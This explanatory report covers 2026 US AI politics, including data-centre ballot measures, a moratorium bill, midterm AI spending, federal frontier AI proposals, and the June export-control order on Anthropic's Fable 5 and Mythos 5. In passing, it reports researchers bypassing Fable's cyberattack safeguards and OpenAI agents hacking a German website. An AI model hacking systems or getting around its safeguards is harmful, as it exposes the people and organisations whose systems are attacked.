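Americans can vote directly on data centres, the buildings full of computers that train and run AI models. On 3 November 2026, the day of the midterm elections, communities in at least ten states voted on 41 local measures about them. All but one went against data centres (Trapnell, 2026, *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*). Ohio held 21 of the votes. Granville, Urbana and three other places in the state banned data centres outright, and four more banned any that use over 25 megawatts of power. A local organiser said several Ohio measures passed with at least 70 percent of the vote (Ruddock, 2026, *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost*).

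### Bills, water and jobs

Electricity bills come up in almost every account of the opposition. A large data centre needs new power lines and generating capacity, and if the utility spreads the cost over all its customers, people who live far from the site pay too. In Georgia, voters elect the Public Service Commission, which regulates utilities. Democrats won two of its five seats in special elections in 2025, when the effect of data centres on bills was a major issue. They won a third in November 2026, which Ruddock says gave them control for the first time since 1996.

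Trapnell also lists water use, noise from cooling systems and generators, and the land the sites take up. *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message* (Betz, 2026) mentions local control. *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Mahoney, 2026) mentions pollution, which Black environmental organisers have been fighting for years.

Developers offer construction work, investment and tax revenue, and opponents reply that the public pays for these through tax breaks. Texas exempts data centres from its sales tax, which Ruddock says is projected to cost close to $3.3 billion. A campaigner in El Paso told her that rural voters compared the billions for data centres with the closure of their schools. Trapnell's list of voters' worries does not include the fear that AI itself will replace workers. National politicians have done more than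 town campaigns to connect data centres with that fear.

A town that wants lower bills or less noise will be satisfied if the company builds elsewhere, whether in the next county or another country. Most of these complaints therefore give a president no particular reason to negotiate with China. They could still slow the American industry, and the public anger behind them gave members of Congress a chance to propose broader measures.

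### The moratorium bill

Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, a New York Democrat, announced the most ambitious proposal, the AI Data Center Moratorium Act, on 25 March 2026. Sanders presented it as a response to a technological revolution that Congress barely understands and a few billionaires control (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*). The Associated Press judged the bill unlikely to advance in either chamber (*Ocasio-Cortez and Sanders push bill to impose AI data center moratorium*, carried by PBS, 2026). Ocasio-Cortez introduced the House version only in June, with nine Democratic co-sponsors (Broadband Breakfast, *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, 2026).

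Section 2 of the Senate text of the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (U.S. Senate) lists findings, most of them warnings from people in the industry. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, predicts that AI could displace half of entry-level white-collar jobs within five years. The AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton puts the chance that AI wipes out humanity at 10 to 20 percent. Two of the quotations fit poorly with a bill that would halt construction only in the United States. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said he would support a pause if he knew that other countries and companies were pausing too, and Amodei said he would favour trying to slow down if other countries did.

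Section 3 contains the moratorium. It covers any site that develops or runs AI models "at scale", a phrase the bill does not define. It also covers any site with a capacity above 20 megawatts that has either liquid cooling or at least 20 kilowatts of power for a single rack of servers. Nobody could begin or continue building such a site, or upgrade an existing one, until Congress had passed laws ensuring that:

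- the federal government reviews and approves AI products before their release
- workers share in the gains from AI, through policies that prevent job displacement and spread the companies' wealth
- new data centres do not raise electricity bills, harm the environment or receive subsidies
- affected communities can reject a data centre, and those that go ahead create union jobs

Even then the moratorium would continue unless one of those laws expressly ended it. It has no expiry date, so a deadlocked Congress would leave it in force indefinitely. Meanwhile the energy secretary would publish a quarterly report on each data centre's water and energy use, emissions, noise, wages, and temporary and permanent jobs. The secretary could use subpoenas and inspections to check the figures. Existing data centres could continue operating, so companies could keep training models on the computers they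 already had.

Section 4 would require the commerce secretary to ban exports of computing hardware for AI data centres, or for training or running AI at scale, to any country without laws "comparable" to those listed above. The hardware includes chips, complete computers and networking equipment. The ban would also cover re-exports from one foreign country to another.

The ban would start on the day the bill became law, when the United States would not yet have the laws in question. Few if any countries have a similar combination of rules on government approval, wealth sharing and union jobs. Taken literally, section 4 could therefore stop sales of AI chips to Britain and Japan as well as to China. It would also prevent American companies from getting around the bill by shipping their hardware abroad and building there.

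The condition applies only to exports. A country could buy American chips again by passing comparable laws, even if it never paused construction itself. The American moratorium does not depend on what other countries do, so the bill would not lift it if China kept building. The bill also offers China no reward for stopping beyond access to hardware, which would be worth less if China succeeded in its push to make enough chips of its own.

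### Sanders's forum with Chinese scientists

Five weeks after announcing the bill, Sanders held a public discussion at the Capitol on AI risk and international cooperation. Broadband Breakfast's *Sanders Convenes Chinese and American Computer Scientists* (2026) describes a livestreamed panel of about 75 minutes on 29 April. Max Tegmark of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and David Krueger of the University of Montreal took part, and Xue Lan of Tsinghua University and Zeng Yi of the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance joined online from China.

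Xue said it was inaccurate to describe the United States and China as being in an AI race, according to Axios' *Sanders splits with Washington on AI arms race with China* (2026). He thought the real competition was a global one to build safe and reliable models. He acknowledged the geopolitical rivalry but thought the two countries could set aside "safe zones" for work on AI safety. Responsible Statecraft reports that he also complained that the international community had dealt poorly with existential risks and the possibility of rapid job losses. The panellists wanted scientists from both countries to work together on global safety standards.

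Shared standards are much easier to ask for than a halt, because scientists can agree on a test for dangerous behaviour without settling which country's companies may build what. Xue does not negotiate for Beijing, so nothing he said committed the Chinese government. The forum is better evidence of what Sanders was willing to do, since he had just proposed stopping construction in the United States and was now publicly seeking a matching policy in China.

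Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and the technology investor Marc Andreessen criticised Sanders for including Chinese scientists in his forum. Sanders replied that if Trump could sit down with Xi Jinping, scientists from the two countries could sit down too, according to Semafor's *Sanders convenes US, Chinese scientists on AI* (2026). Responsible Statecraft reported that he also said he was "surprised and delighted" that AI safety appeared to be on the agenda for the two presidents' coming summit. The White House had evidently accepted some discussion with China before the forum, so Sanders cannot take credit for that.

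### Would limits at home hand China the lead?

Conservative media made the harshest version of the complaint. On the day of the forum, Stoll's Daily Wire article *Bernie Sanders Partners With China In Anti-AI Crusade* presented the senator as working with people close to the Chinese Communist Party and quoted a claim that China was "desperate to use the left" to set America back. By Putnam's reasoning about pressure from adversaries, praise from Chinese officials or professors could hurt an American campaign for limits, however good its arguments.

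A more serious objection applies whatever anyone's loyalties are. Training and running AI takes enormous computing power, so a country that stops building data centres while its rival continues will probably fall behind. If the United States halted construction on its own, China would have no reason to offer concessions in return. Once China was ahead, it would have less reason to accept any limit.

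Supporters of domestic rules can reply that foreign governments have little reason to trust an American promise to restrain companies that no American law restrains. If a regulator with inspectors and penalties already existed, a president could make promises the government was able to keep. A successor could not drop a statute as easily as a political commitment, because Congress would have to repeal it. In Putnam's terms, existing rules reduce the danger of involuntary defection.

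*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes that each country regulate its own frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models of the time. An international agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency would monitor and certify these national regimes, and countries without a certified regime could not import advanced chips. Section 4 of the moratorium bill uses the same incentive, but the commerce secretary would apply it, with no international body to decide which foreign laws were good enough.

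The credibility argument supports licensing and inspection much better than it supports a moratorium. Licensing shows that the government can control its companies, and it leaves negotiators with something to trade, such as a lower ceiling on what the companies may build. An unconditional halt gives up that concession before the talks start. The nuclear freeze campaign avoided this problem by asking both superpowers to stop together. Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez could similarly make the moratorium start when China adopts an equivalent one, which would also satisfy the conditions that Hassabis and Amodei set in the bill's findings.

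### The midterm elections

In the midterms, halfway through a president's term, Americans elect the whole House of Representatives and about a third of the Senate. Democrats won control of Congress in 2026. Chow (2026) reports in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* that opposition to data centres helped shape key races.

When candidates discussed data centres, they talked about the cost of living and who was getting favours from the government, and rarely about the future of AI. Sherrod Brown, who won a Senate seat in Ohio, accused the Republican incumbent, Jon Husted, of giving away $2.5 billion to out-of-state corporations. Husted had sponsored a bill to stop households and small businesses from paying for the grid upgrades that data centres need, but it failed to pass. In South Carolina, Annie Andrews called Senator Darline Graham "Data Center Darline" and beat her. According to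 Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026), Democratic-aligned campaigns and groups spent $140 million on advertisements against data centres.

That is far more than the AI industry's own political committees spent. A super PAC is a committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections as long as it does not coordinate with a candidate. AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats, according to figures that Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, takes from a tracker run by the writer Molly White. (A widely quoted total of $250 million includes the cryptocurrency industry, which spent more than twice as much as AI did. Most of the famous money against Brown in Ohio was about crypto.)

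The AI money was also split. Leading the Future, whose large donors include Andreessen and the OpenAI president Greg Brockman, wants light regulation and a single national rulebook that overrides state laws. Public First, which has significant backing from Anthropic, wants stronger safeguards. Each supports candidates from both parties. The table shows races in which one or both sides spent money. The figures for the first two races are from Stan, and the rest are from White (2026), *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*.

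| Race | AI-related spending | Result |
|---|---|---|
| New York 12th District, Democratic primary | Leading the Future: over $8.1 million against Alex Bores. Public First: about $15 million for him | Bores lost to Micah Lasher |
| South Carolina Senate | Leading the Future: $4.8 million for Graham (R) | Graham lost |
| Colorado 8th District | Public First: $600,000 against Gabe Evans (R) | Evans lost |
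| North Carolina 1st District | Leading the Future: $509,000 for Laurie Buckhout (R) in her primary. Guardrails Alliance, which favours regulation: $612,000 against her in the general election | Buckhout lost |
| Alabama 2nd District | Public First: $960,000 for Rhett Marques (R) in his primary | Marques lost |
| Nebraska Senate | Public First: $263,000 for Pete Ricketts (R) in his primary | Ricketts won |

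Although Bores had co-written New York's RAISE Act, a law on the safety of frontier models, his race was a poor referendum on regulation. Lasher also campaigned on AI safety, so either winner would have favoured it. Public First also outspent Leading the Future there and still lost.

Republicans backed by either side mostly lost, which suggests a bad year for Republicans more than a verdict on AI rules. Newsweek found that 13 of the 15 House Republicans who had lost at the time of its count were "AI boosters" on its own scorecard. That figure means little without knowing how many Republicans in close seats were boosters, because if nearly all of them were, almost any set of defeated Republicans would look the same. A proper test would compare boosters and sceptics from the same party in similar districts. Ruddock, who welcomes the data centre results, warns that a single issue rarely decides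 a statewide or national race, and mentions grocery prices, corruption and immigration enforcement as other concerns.

The local ballot measures are better evidence of how much data centres matter to voters, since people voted on data centres and nothing else. But they voted on sites near their homes, and a vote to keep a data centre out of Granville does not show support for an agreement with Beijing.

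The elections probably changed politicians' expectations more than they settled what voters think. Leading the Future began with about $100 million and has just over $20 million left, and its largest bet on a competitive general election failed. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that AI super PACs were changing tactics in response to a bipartisan backlash even before election day. By then, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said that AI money in politics was clearly not working. A legislator considering a vote for strict rules now has less reason to fear the industry's money.

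The backlash may have some effects without action by Congress. The governors-elect of Georgia and Maine have called for pauses in data centre construction, and Gina Hinojosa, who won in Texas, urged her predecessor to impose one. Companies could respond by building in friendlier states, but if enough large states acted together, they could slow American construction even if no foreign government had offered anything in return.

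### Trump between "hoax" and "guardrails"

Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned in September 2026, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #81* (2026) describes a surge of public attention afterwards. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science, added to that attention by putting the risk of extinction within a decade above 10 percent.

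Congress was already hearing bad news about AI. *Congress goes quiet as AI safety concerns mount* (Irwin, 4 September 2026) described OpenAI agents that had hacked into a German website, and reported that Sanders and Representative Greg Casar had announced a bill to ban superintelligence, AI far more capable than people at nearly all intellectual work. Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, wrote on 13 September that the week's warnings meant Congress could not wait (*With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, 2026). By 14 September, reporters had details of a Senate draft that would let the government block unsafe models and would override state AI laws (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026). Senators do not negotiate a draft like that in a few days, so at least some of this work must have begun before the September warnings.

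Trump initially dismissed fears of AI destroying humanity, calling them a "hoax" on 14 September, the Associated Press reported. On 4 October, he announced an AI task force called the Super Intelligence Force, under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. In early November, Reuters quoted him as saying "I don't mind guardrails", provided they did not leave the United States far behind China. His tone had changed, but on 19 November he was still telling foreign leaders that the United States opposed "robust regulation".

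Coxon and the voters may well deserve some credit, since a president whose party is about to lose Congress has an obvious motive to sound less dismissive of something that frightens people. But the administration's policy had started to change months earlier. Officials had spent months dismissing the idea that AI endangered national security. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) dates the shift to April, when Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unprecedented abilities in cyberattack and defence. The order that cut foreigners off from Anthropic's strongest models came in June. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, by the advocacy group ARI, reports that by the summer the administration was regularly preventing companies from releasing frontier models, on criteria it did not specify.

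So the government was blocking releases before the president called the danger a hoax. In this case his language is a poor guide to policy in either direction. Security fears explain the timing of the earlier shift better than public hostility does, and putting an intelligence chief in charge of the task force is consistent with that.

The president also accepted guardrails on AI, which is not what the campaigns were demanding. Voters complained about bills, water and subsidies. Trump had told communities in August that they should refuse data centres only if they wanted to be "backwards and poor", and accepting guardrails did not retract that. If the data centre vote had been the main cause of his concession, one would expect it to concern data centres.

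More recent steps go beyond a change of tone. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the task force has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. This new demand followed both Coxon's resignation and the elections, but it also followed a run of incidents involving the models themselves, which could have alarmed the White House whether or not voters cared.

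The condition about China could be used to argue for or against diplomacy. A president who will accept guardrails only if the United States keeps its lead can cite China as a reason to refuse them, but could also accept much stricter ones if an agreement got China to adopt them too.

### Three federal proposals and the rest of the world

By early December members of Congress had three serious proposals for regulating frontier AI, none of which is law. Hashim and colleagues report that all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, establish a system of evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws. In July, Bullock called an earlier draft, the Great American AI Act, the best federal framework so far but harmful on balance because it would have overridden such laws.

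The FRONTIER Act, from Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, is the least prescriptive of the three and sets no binding federal safety standards. A revised version in November added a category of catastrophic risk from AI that trains more powerful successors, according to *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). Schiff's MONITOR Act would require companies to get government approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from the Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and the Republican Celeste Maloy, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and let the government limit how fast capabilities grow.

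FRONTIER is not limited to American companies. The July version defines a frontier developer as any entity "operating in interstate or foreign commerce" that has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations (Office of Rep. Trahan, *FRONTIER Act Section-by-Section Summary*, 2026). The definition does not depend on nationality, so a Chinese company selling a model above that threshold to American customers would appear to fall under it. This partly answers the complaint that regulation burdens only American firms. Enforcement against foreign companies would be harder, because an American regulator can fine a company's business in the United States but cannot enter a laboratory in Beijing.

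According to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), the Act would have given a permanent legal basis to CAISI, the Commerce Department's centre for AI standards, and its director would have overseen assessments of both American and foreign competitors' AI systems. Such assessments could clear up some of the confusion about who is ahead, but they could also be used to argue that China is too close behind for the United States to slow down.

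The sponsors of SAFE AI presented it as a measure for Americans' safety. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), Jacobs and Maloy talk about public safety, clear rules and the freedom of states to go further. Beyer calls the outline a road map to a safer future "for the country and the world", but none of them mentions China, a treaty or conditions on exports. Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez, by contrast, wrote foreign governments' laws into the text of the moratorium bill.

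These proposals matter to diplomacy mainly because of the powers they would create. If the United States and China agreed to slow down, an American president would need a legal way to make companies comply and a way to check that they had. MONITOR's licences would help with models that companies want to sell, but would do less to reassure a foreign government that feared a decisive advantage, because a company could train a more powerful system and use it only internally. SAFE AI's evaluators and limits on capability growth come closer to what such a deal would require, but Hashim and colleagues note that most of its measures would take 18 months to start. Even if Congress passed it in January 2027, those measures would not start until mid-2028, a few months before the presidential election.

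## The June 2026 order that cut foreigners off from Anthropic's strongest models

In June 2026, no American law clearly allowed the government to recall an AI model. When officials decided that Anthropic's newest models were too dangerous to leave on the market, they instead used export law, which governs what foreigners may receive. Anthropic responded by switching the models off for everyone. Over the next two and a half weeks, allied governments lobbied to get them back.

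### From the release to the return

Anthropic first showed Mythos to selected companies and agencies in April, in a programme called Project Glasswing. The model is unusually good at finding flaws in software, and Glasswing let defenders repair their systems before attackers could exploit the flaws. By June Anthropic had given access to organisations in more than 15 countries, including some in healthcare, power and water, according to The Nightly's *Donald Trump and G7 leaders discuss AI access deal for trusted allies* (2026). Anthropic offered the European Union access only in early June, after weeks of talks, and the EU lost the offer days later, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026).

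On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of a new model. Fable 5 was for the general public and had safeguards that blocked requests useful for cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only a few Glasswing partners could use it. A person close to the company told Freifeld of Reuters that the government had tested Fable and approved its release.

Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, then found a way around some of Fable's safeguards. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, passed the finding to the administration, according to *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026). David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, said that officials then asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the model and that the company refused, according to *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026).

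At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, requiring it to get a licence before any foreign national could use its two strongest models. The rule covered foreigners both abroad and in the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. Lutnick also threatened criminal penalties, according to PYMNTS's *Commerce Department Threatened Anthropic With Criminal Charges Over AI Models*. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for every customer, including Americans, but kept its older models running.

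Company staff met officials almost daily after that. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts, some of them from Nvidia and Adobe, signed an open letter asking the administration to drop the restrictions. On 26 June Lutnick let a list of organisations use Mythos 5 again. The list included over 100 American companies and federal agencies, according to Bove's *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026). Foreign employees of these organisations and of Anthropic could use the model too. The controls still applied to every other organisation, and Lutnick kept the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). On 30 June he withdrew the controls on both models.

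| From | Who could use Fable 5 | Who could use Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | The general public | A small number of Glasswing partners |
| 12 June | No customers | No customers |
| 26 June | No customers | Over 100 approved American companies and agencies |
| 1 July | The general public, worldwide | Approved American organisations, with foreign partners still waiting |

Mythos 5's foreign users did not immediately regain access when the controls ended. Anthropic said in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it was still coordinating with the government over access for Glasswing's other partners, both American and foreign.

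### Why the government acted

According to Freifeld, who saw the letter, Lutnick cited an unacceptable risk that the models could reach military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern. Sacks said the flaw in Fable's safeguards had made a working cyber weapon possible. A senior official quoted in Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* blamed Anthropic's handling of the problem.

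Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the bypass was narrow and had exposed only minor, already known flaws. After two weeks of testing, the company reported that several other models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could reproduce the results in Amazon's report. It still trained a new filter, which it says blocks the technique in over 99 percent of cases.

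If Kimi could do the same things, taking Fable away from Chinese military intelligence did little to reduce the risk from this flaw. Officials could still reasonably have feared that one bypass would lead to a worse one, since only Fable's safeguards kept the public from using the abilities of Mythos. But some of the officials involved later came to see the document behind the alarm as misleading, according to a New York Times report cited in *The Anthropic episode*, an article by Christakis, a law professor at the University of Grenoble Alpes.

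Many observers suspected that the government held a grudge against Anthropic. Earlier in the year Anthropic had refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon had blacklisted it. Fortune (2026) suggested that the order may have had less to do with foreigners than with Anthropic. Pete Hegseth, who runs the Pentagon, publicly celebrated the order, and Rozenshtein notes reports that the government did not plan similar controls on models with comparable abilities. Two weeks later, though, OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. That makes a pure vendetta less likely, although the government only asked OpenAI to limit access, whereas it had ordered Anthropic to. According to Feedbagel's *Trump administration blocks allies from accessing Anthropic's advanced AI model Mythos*,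 Semafor reported another motive, suspected Chinese access to Mythos, which would fit the reason Lutnick gave.

American voters hardly appear in these accounts. The documented pressure came from one large company with direct access to senior officials, and even that is partly disputed. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department's export control bureau, told a House committee in July that the decision rested on an evaluation of the risks and "wasn't based on a phone call", according to S&P Global (2026).

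### What an "is informed" letter does

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security decides which civilian technologies need a licence before they leave the United States. It normally publishes a rule that applies to everyone, but it can also privately notify one company, in an "is informed" letter, that specific transactions now need a licence. The requirement takes effect at once, without public comment. Kessler told the committee that such letters do not need formal approval from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary licence applications, and that no such review took place in this case.

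The bureau had used these letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular buyers in China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*. Applying one to Fable required three more legal steps, and lawyers objected to each.

1. **The model had to count as controlled technology.** A rule from the last days of the Biden administration had covered the weights of advanced models, but the Trump administration abandoned it in May 2025. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) says that the department had never before treated a model itself, as opposed to its weights or source code, as a controlled item.
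2. **Using the model had to count as exporting it.** American law treats the release of controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as a "deemed export" to that person's home country. But people who use Fable never receive the model. They send a question over the internet and get an answer, while the weights stay on the company's servers. In advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014, the bureau had taken the view that remote use of cloud software is not an export.
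3. **The law had to allow a ban on all foreigners.** Lutnick cited a regulation aimed at military intelligence in a few named countries, such as China and Russia, and used it to restrict Canadians and Japanese as well. He also cited a statute that permits temporary controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. According to Mayer Brown, a worldwide licence requirement on these grounds has no precedent.

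The second step was the most disputed. In January the House of Representatives had passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to remote use. Rozenshtein points out that the House evidently thought existing law did not go that far, but he still considers the government's authority plausible. The regulations define technology broadly enough to include information needed to develop or use a controlled item, so an answer that helped someone build a cyberweapon might itself be a controlled export.

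Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* replies that Lutnick restricted the models as a whole and did not identify any dangerous outputs. It also considers that the government might argue that access could amount to a transfer because of distillation, in which a rival copies a model's abilities by asking it an enormous number of questions and training its own system on the answers. The article responds that the rules on deemed exports exclude the version of ordinary software that runs on a computer, even though a programmer can laboriously reconstruct the source code from it. The possibility of extraction has therefore not been enough in the past to make access a transfer.

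On 18 June members of Congress wrote to the department to ask how it was distinguishing between advanced models (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). On 23 June a legal technology company with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order. Negotiations ended the controls a week later, but the government still claimed the power to impose them. Kessler told the House committee that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the voluntary testing process that Trump had set up by executive order on 2 June.

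Christakis argues that the order singled out foreigners because they were the only users officials had a quick legal way to cut off. Officials seem to have wanted the models off the market for everyone, but the export law they used could not stop an American from using an American product at home. The main emergency statute requires a threat that comes largely from abroad, and it exempts informational materials. The Defense Production Act mostly compels companies to supply things, so it is an awkward basis for a recall.

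If that is right, a law passed for domestic reasons could help American diplomacy. The licensing power in Schiff's MONITOR Act, for example, would let a president hold back a model without telling every ally that its citizens were a security risk.

### The "kill switch"

For years Europeans had debated whether an American president might use a "kill switch", ordering companies to shut off services that other countries depend on. Many thought this far-fetched. The French member of parliament Philippe Latombe said the June order proved them wrong. The French AI and Digital Council, an advisory body, wrote that the threat had become real. It recalled that Adobe had suspended its services in Venezuela in 2019 after an executive order from Trump. Venezuela was under American sanctions at the time, but the 2026 order covered America's closest allies.

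Christakis rejects the idea that anyone aimed a kill switch at Europe. The administration first asked Anthropic to withdraw Fable for everyone, and Americans lost the models too. City AM's *Trump to reject UK plea over Anthropic ban* likewise reports that officials originally wanted to force a full withdrawal and were not targeting Britain or Europe.

This is probably right about the motive, but it fits the first two weeks better than what followed. From 26 June, American companies were using Mythos 5 again while foreign organisations were not, perhaps only because officials found American infrastructure operators easier to vet. Even so, a French or British hospital looking for security flaws in its network lacked the best available tool while its American counterparts had begun to get it back.

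The motive for the order may not matter much to governments deciding how far to depend on American AI. They learned that a cabinet secretary could remove a model from their countries in an evening, without consulting them and on evidence nobody had shown them. Christakis accepts this and cites reports that the process amounted to a ninety-minute ultimatum.

The practical damage was limited. Fable 5 had been out for only three days, so nobody can have depended on it very deeply, and Anthropic's older models were still available, though TNW's *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban* describes British hospitals, financial firms and researchers suddenly losing a tool they had built into their work. The next cut-off could be worse if people had relied on the model for a year. Key (2026), in *What Trump’s Anthropic AI ban means for Britain*, worries more that such blocks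 could become frequent, which would leave British companies that build products on American models always a step behind their American competitors.

### What allied governments said and did

Downing Street spent the weekend after the order lobbying the White House for an exemption. Britain's AI Security Institute had helped to test Fable's safeguards before its release. A source told the Telegraph there was "zero chance" of special treatment. American officials indicated that they were more likely to lift the restrictions for the whole world than for particular allies, and they later lifted those on Fable worldwide. Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said the order showed why the country needed "sovereign AI capability", meaning the ability to use and govern AI without a foreign government's permission.

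The European Commission's first response was fairly mild. Its spokesperson Thomas Regnier agreed the new models raised serious security concerns, but said emergency measures "should not be discriminatory against partners" (Bertuzzi, 2026, *US export controls on Anthropic 'should not be discriminatory,' EU Commission warns*). Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's digital chief, said Europe was an economic opportunity, not a security risk (Newman, 2026, *EU calls for cooperation on frontier AI*).

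Canadian Prime Minister Mark Carney said the episode showed the danger of relying on a few models. Bloomberg's *Carney Says Anthropic Ban Shows Risk of Relying on Big AI Models* (2026) reports him saying that "nobody's done anything wrong", but that it would be wrong not to learn from it and diversify. He meant more than building Canadian systems. A company can also diversify by buying from several suppliers. That would have helped in June, when the order named two models from one firm, but it would not help if the suppliers were all American and a future order covered all of them.

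The order's timing made it hard for leaders to leave the matter to officials. The G7, a group of seven large democracies, met at Evian, France, from 15 to 17 June, and the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind joined the leaders for lunch on the last day. Narendra Modi, attending as a guest, called for "broad and inclusive" access to American models, according to DW's *US curbs Anthropic AI access, raising global concerns* (2026). European Commission president Ursula von der Leyen praised American efforts to make AI companies act responsibly and said that European use of the best models was in both sides' interest.

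France's president, Emmanuel Macron, was blunter. He welcomed the American recognition that such models could be dangerous but called the response "strictly nationalist", according to WOKV's *French president urges US to share cutting-edge AI* (2026). He also argued that the restrictions would hurt American companies, because foreigners would stop buying American AI if someone could switch it off overnight.

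Macron faced more pressure at home than most of the other leaders. According to Christakis, the alarm united most of the possible candidates for the French presidency. Jordan Bardella, on the far right, called for support for the French AI company Mistral, and Jean-Luc Mélenchon, on the left, spoke of "a digital colony of the U.S." Gabriel Attal, who is standing for Macron's party, said that "the AI wars have started". With so much agreement among his rivals and would-be successors, Macron could hardly return from Evian having asked only for access.

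The leaders discussed a "trusted partners" scheme that would let selected countries or companies use advanced American models, mainly to defend their computer systems. Macron expected progress within weeks (Stargardter, 2026, *At G7, Macron says he expects progress on broadening access*). As of 22 June, the Americans had still made no commitment (Chandler, 2026, *Anthropic’s Fable 5 Withdrawal Underscores Importance and Difficulty of ‘sovereign AI’ Strategies*).

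### New decisions and old plans

Much of what looked like a reaction to the order predated it. Canada launched a national strategy promising a "sovereign AI foundation" on 4 June, eight days before Lutnick's letter, according to Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Question Period Note* (2026). Britain already had its £500 million Sovereign AI Fund, and the European Commission had presented plans for large computing centres and laws to strengthen European cloud, AI and chip companies. The order did give supporters of these measures a much better argument.

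The new steps were smaller. Britain requested an exemption, the Commission asked for equal treatment, and several governments began talking about trusted partners. In their joint statement, the G7 leaders told finance officials, regulators and cybersecurity experts to assess how frontier AI might affect financial stability, productivity and labour markets. Macron promised more money for French AI in case international cooperation broke down. This was the closest thing to a new policy of independence in the weeks after the order, although a summit promise does not itself commit funds.

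### Alternatives, or a place on the list

Many Europeans concluded that they needed alternatives to American AI. Clemens Fuest, the president of the German economic research institute ifo, called for more data centres, chip factories and energy infrastructure in the EU. He put Europe's share of the world's AI infrastructure at under 5 percent, compared with 75 percent for the United States and 15 percent for China. A gap that large supports his case for building, but it would also take a long time to close. Chinese models with downloadable weights are a quicker alternative, and an American official cannot switch them off once someone has a copy. The cybersecurity experts pointed out in their open letter that Kimi was still freely available while Fable was not.

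One could also conclude that allies need to stay close to the United States. Europe cannot replace a model like Mythos soon, and hospitals and banks need protection now. Christakis thinks giving up such tools on principle would only weaken European defenders. A government that accepts this should focus on getting onto the American list of trusted partners and avoid quarrels that might get it removed.

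Governments' actions that June fit the second conclusion better. Britain, France, India and the EU all pressed for access within days, and none gave up American models. Even Macron's threat to stop buying was an argument for restoring access. By Putnam's reasoning, the order had left allies worse off without an agreement with the United States, which should make them readier to accept American conditions. Spending on European or Canadian AI would reduce that harm, but only after some years, so it made sense for Macron to ask for access and promise funding on the same day.

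Loyalty to the United States did not seem to help countries much, which made the list hard to rely on. Britain, one of the closest US allies, got nothing that other countries did not. The only list Lutnick issued in June contained only American organisations, and he could remove any of them. Allies got Fable back because he lifted the controls for everyone. Anthropic's new safeguards and its talks with officials probably influenced that decision more than anything Starmer or Macron said.

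Access remained uncertain after the controls ended. The EU's cybersecurity agency did not begin testing Mythos 5 until September, after months of talks, according to TNW's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. By then Anthropic had released Mythos 5.1 without first giving it to Britain's AI Security Institute, though comparable American organisations did get it. British officials suspected the company of aligning itself with the administration. Anthropic did not explain its decision. OpenAI gave the institute GPT-6 Astra to test before release at about the same time, so this may have been Anthropic's own choice and not a new American policy. Either way, Britain lost early access to a frontier model, and there was no government order it could ask Trump to lift.

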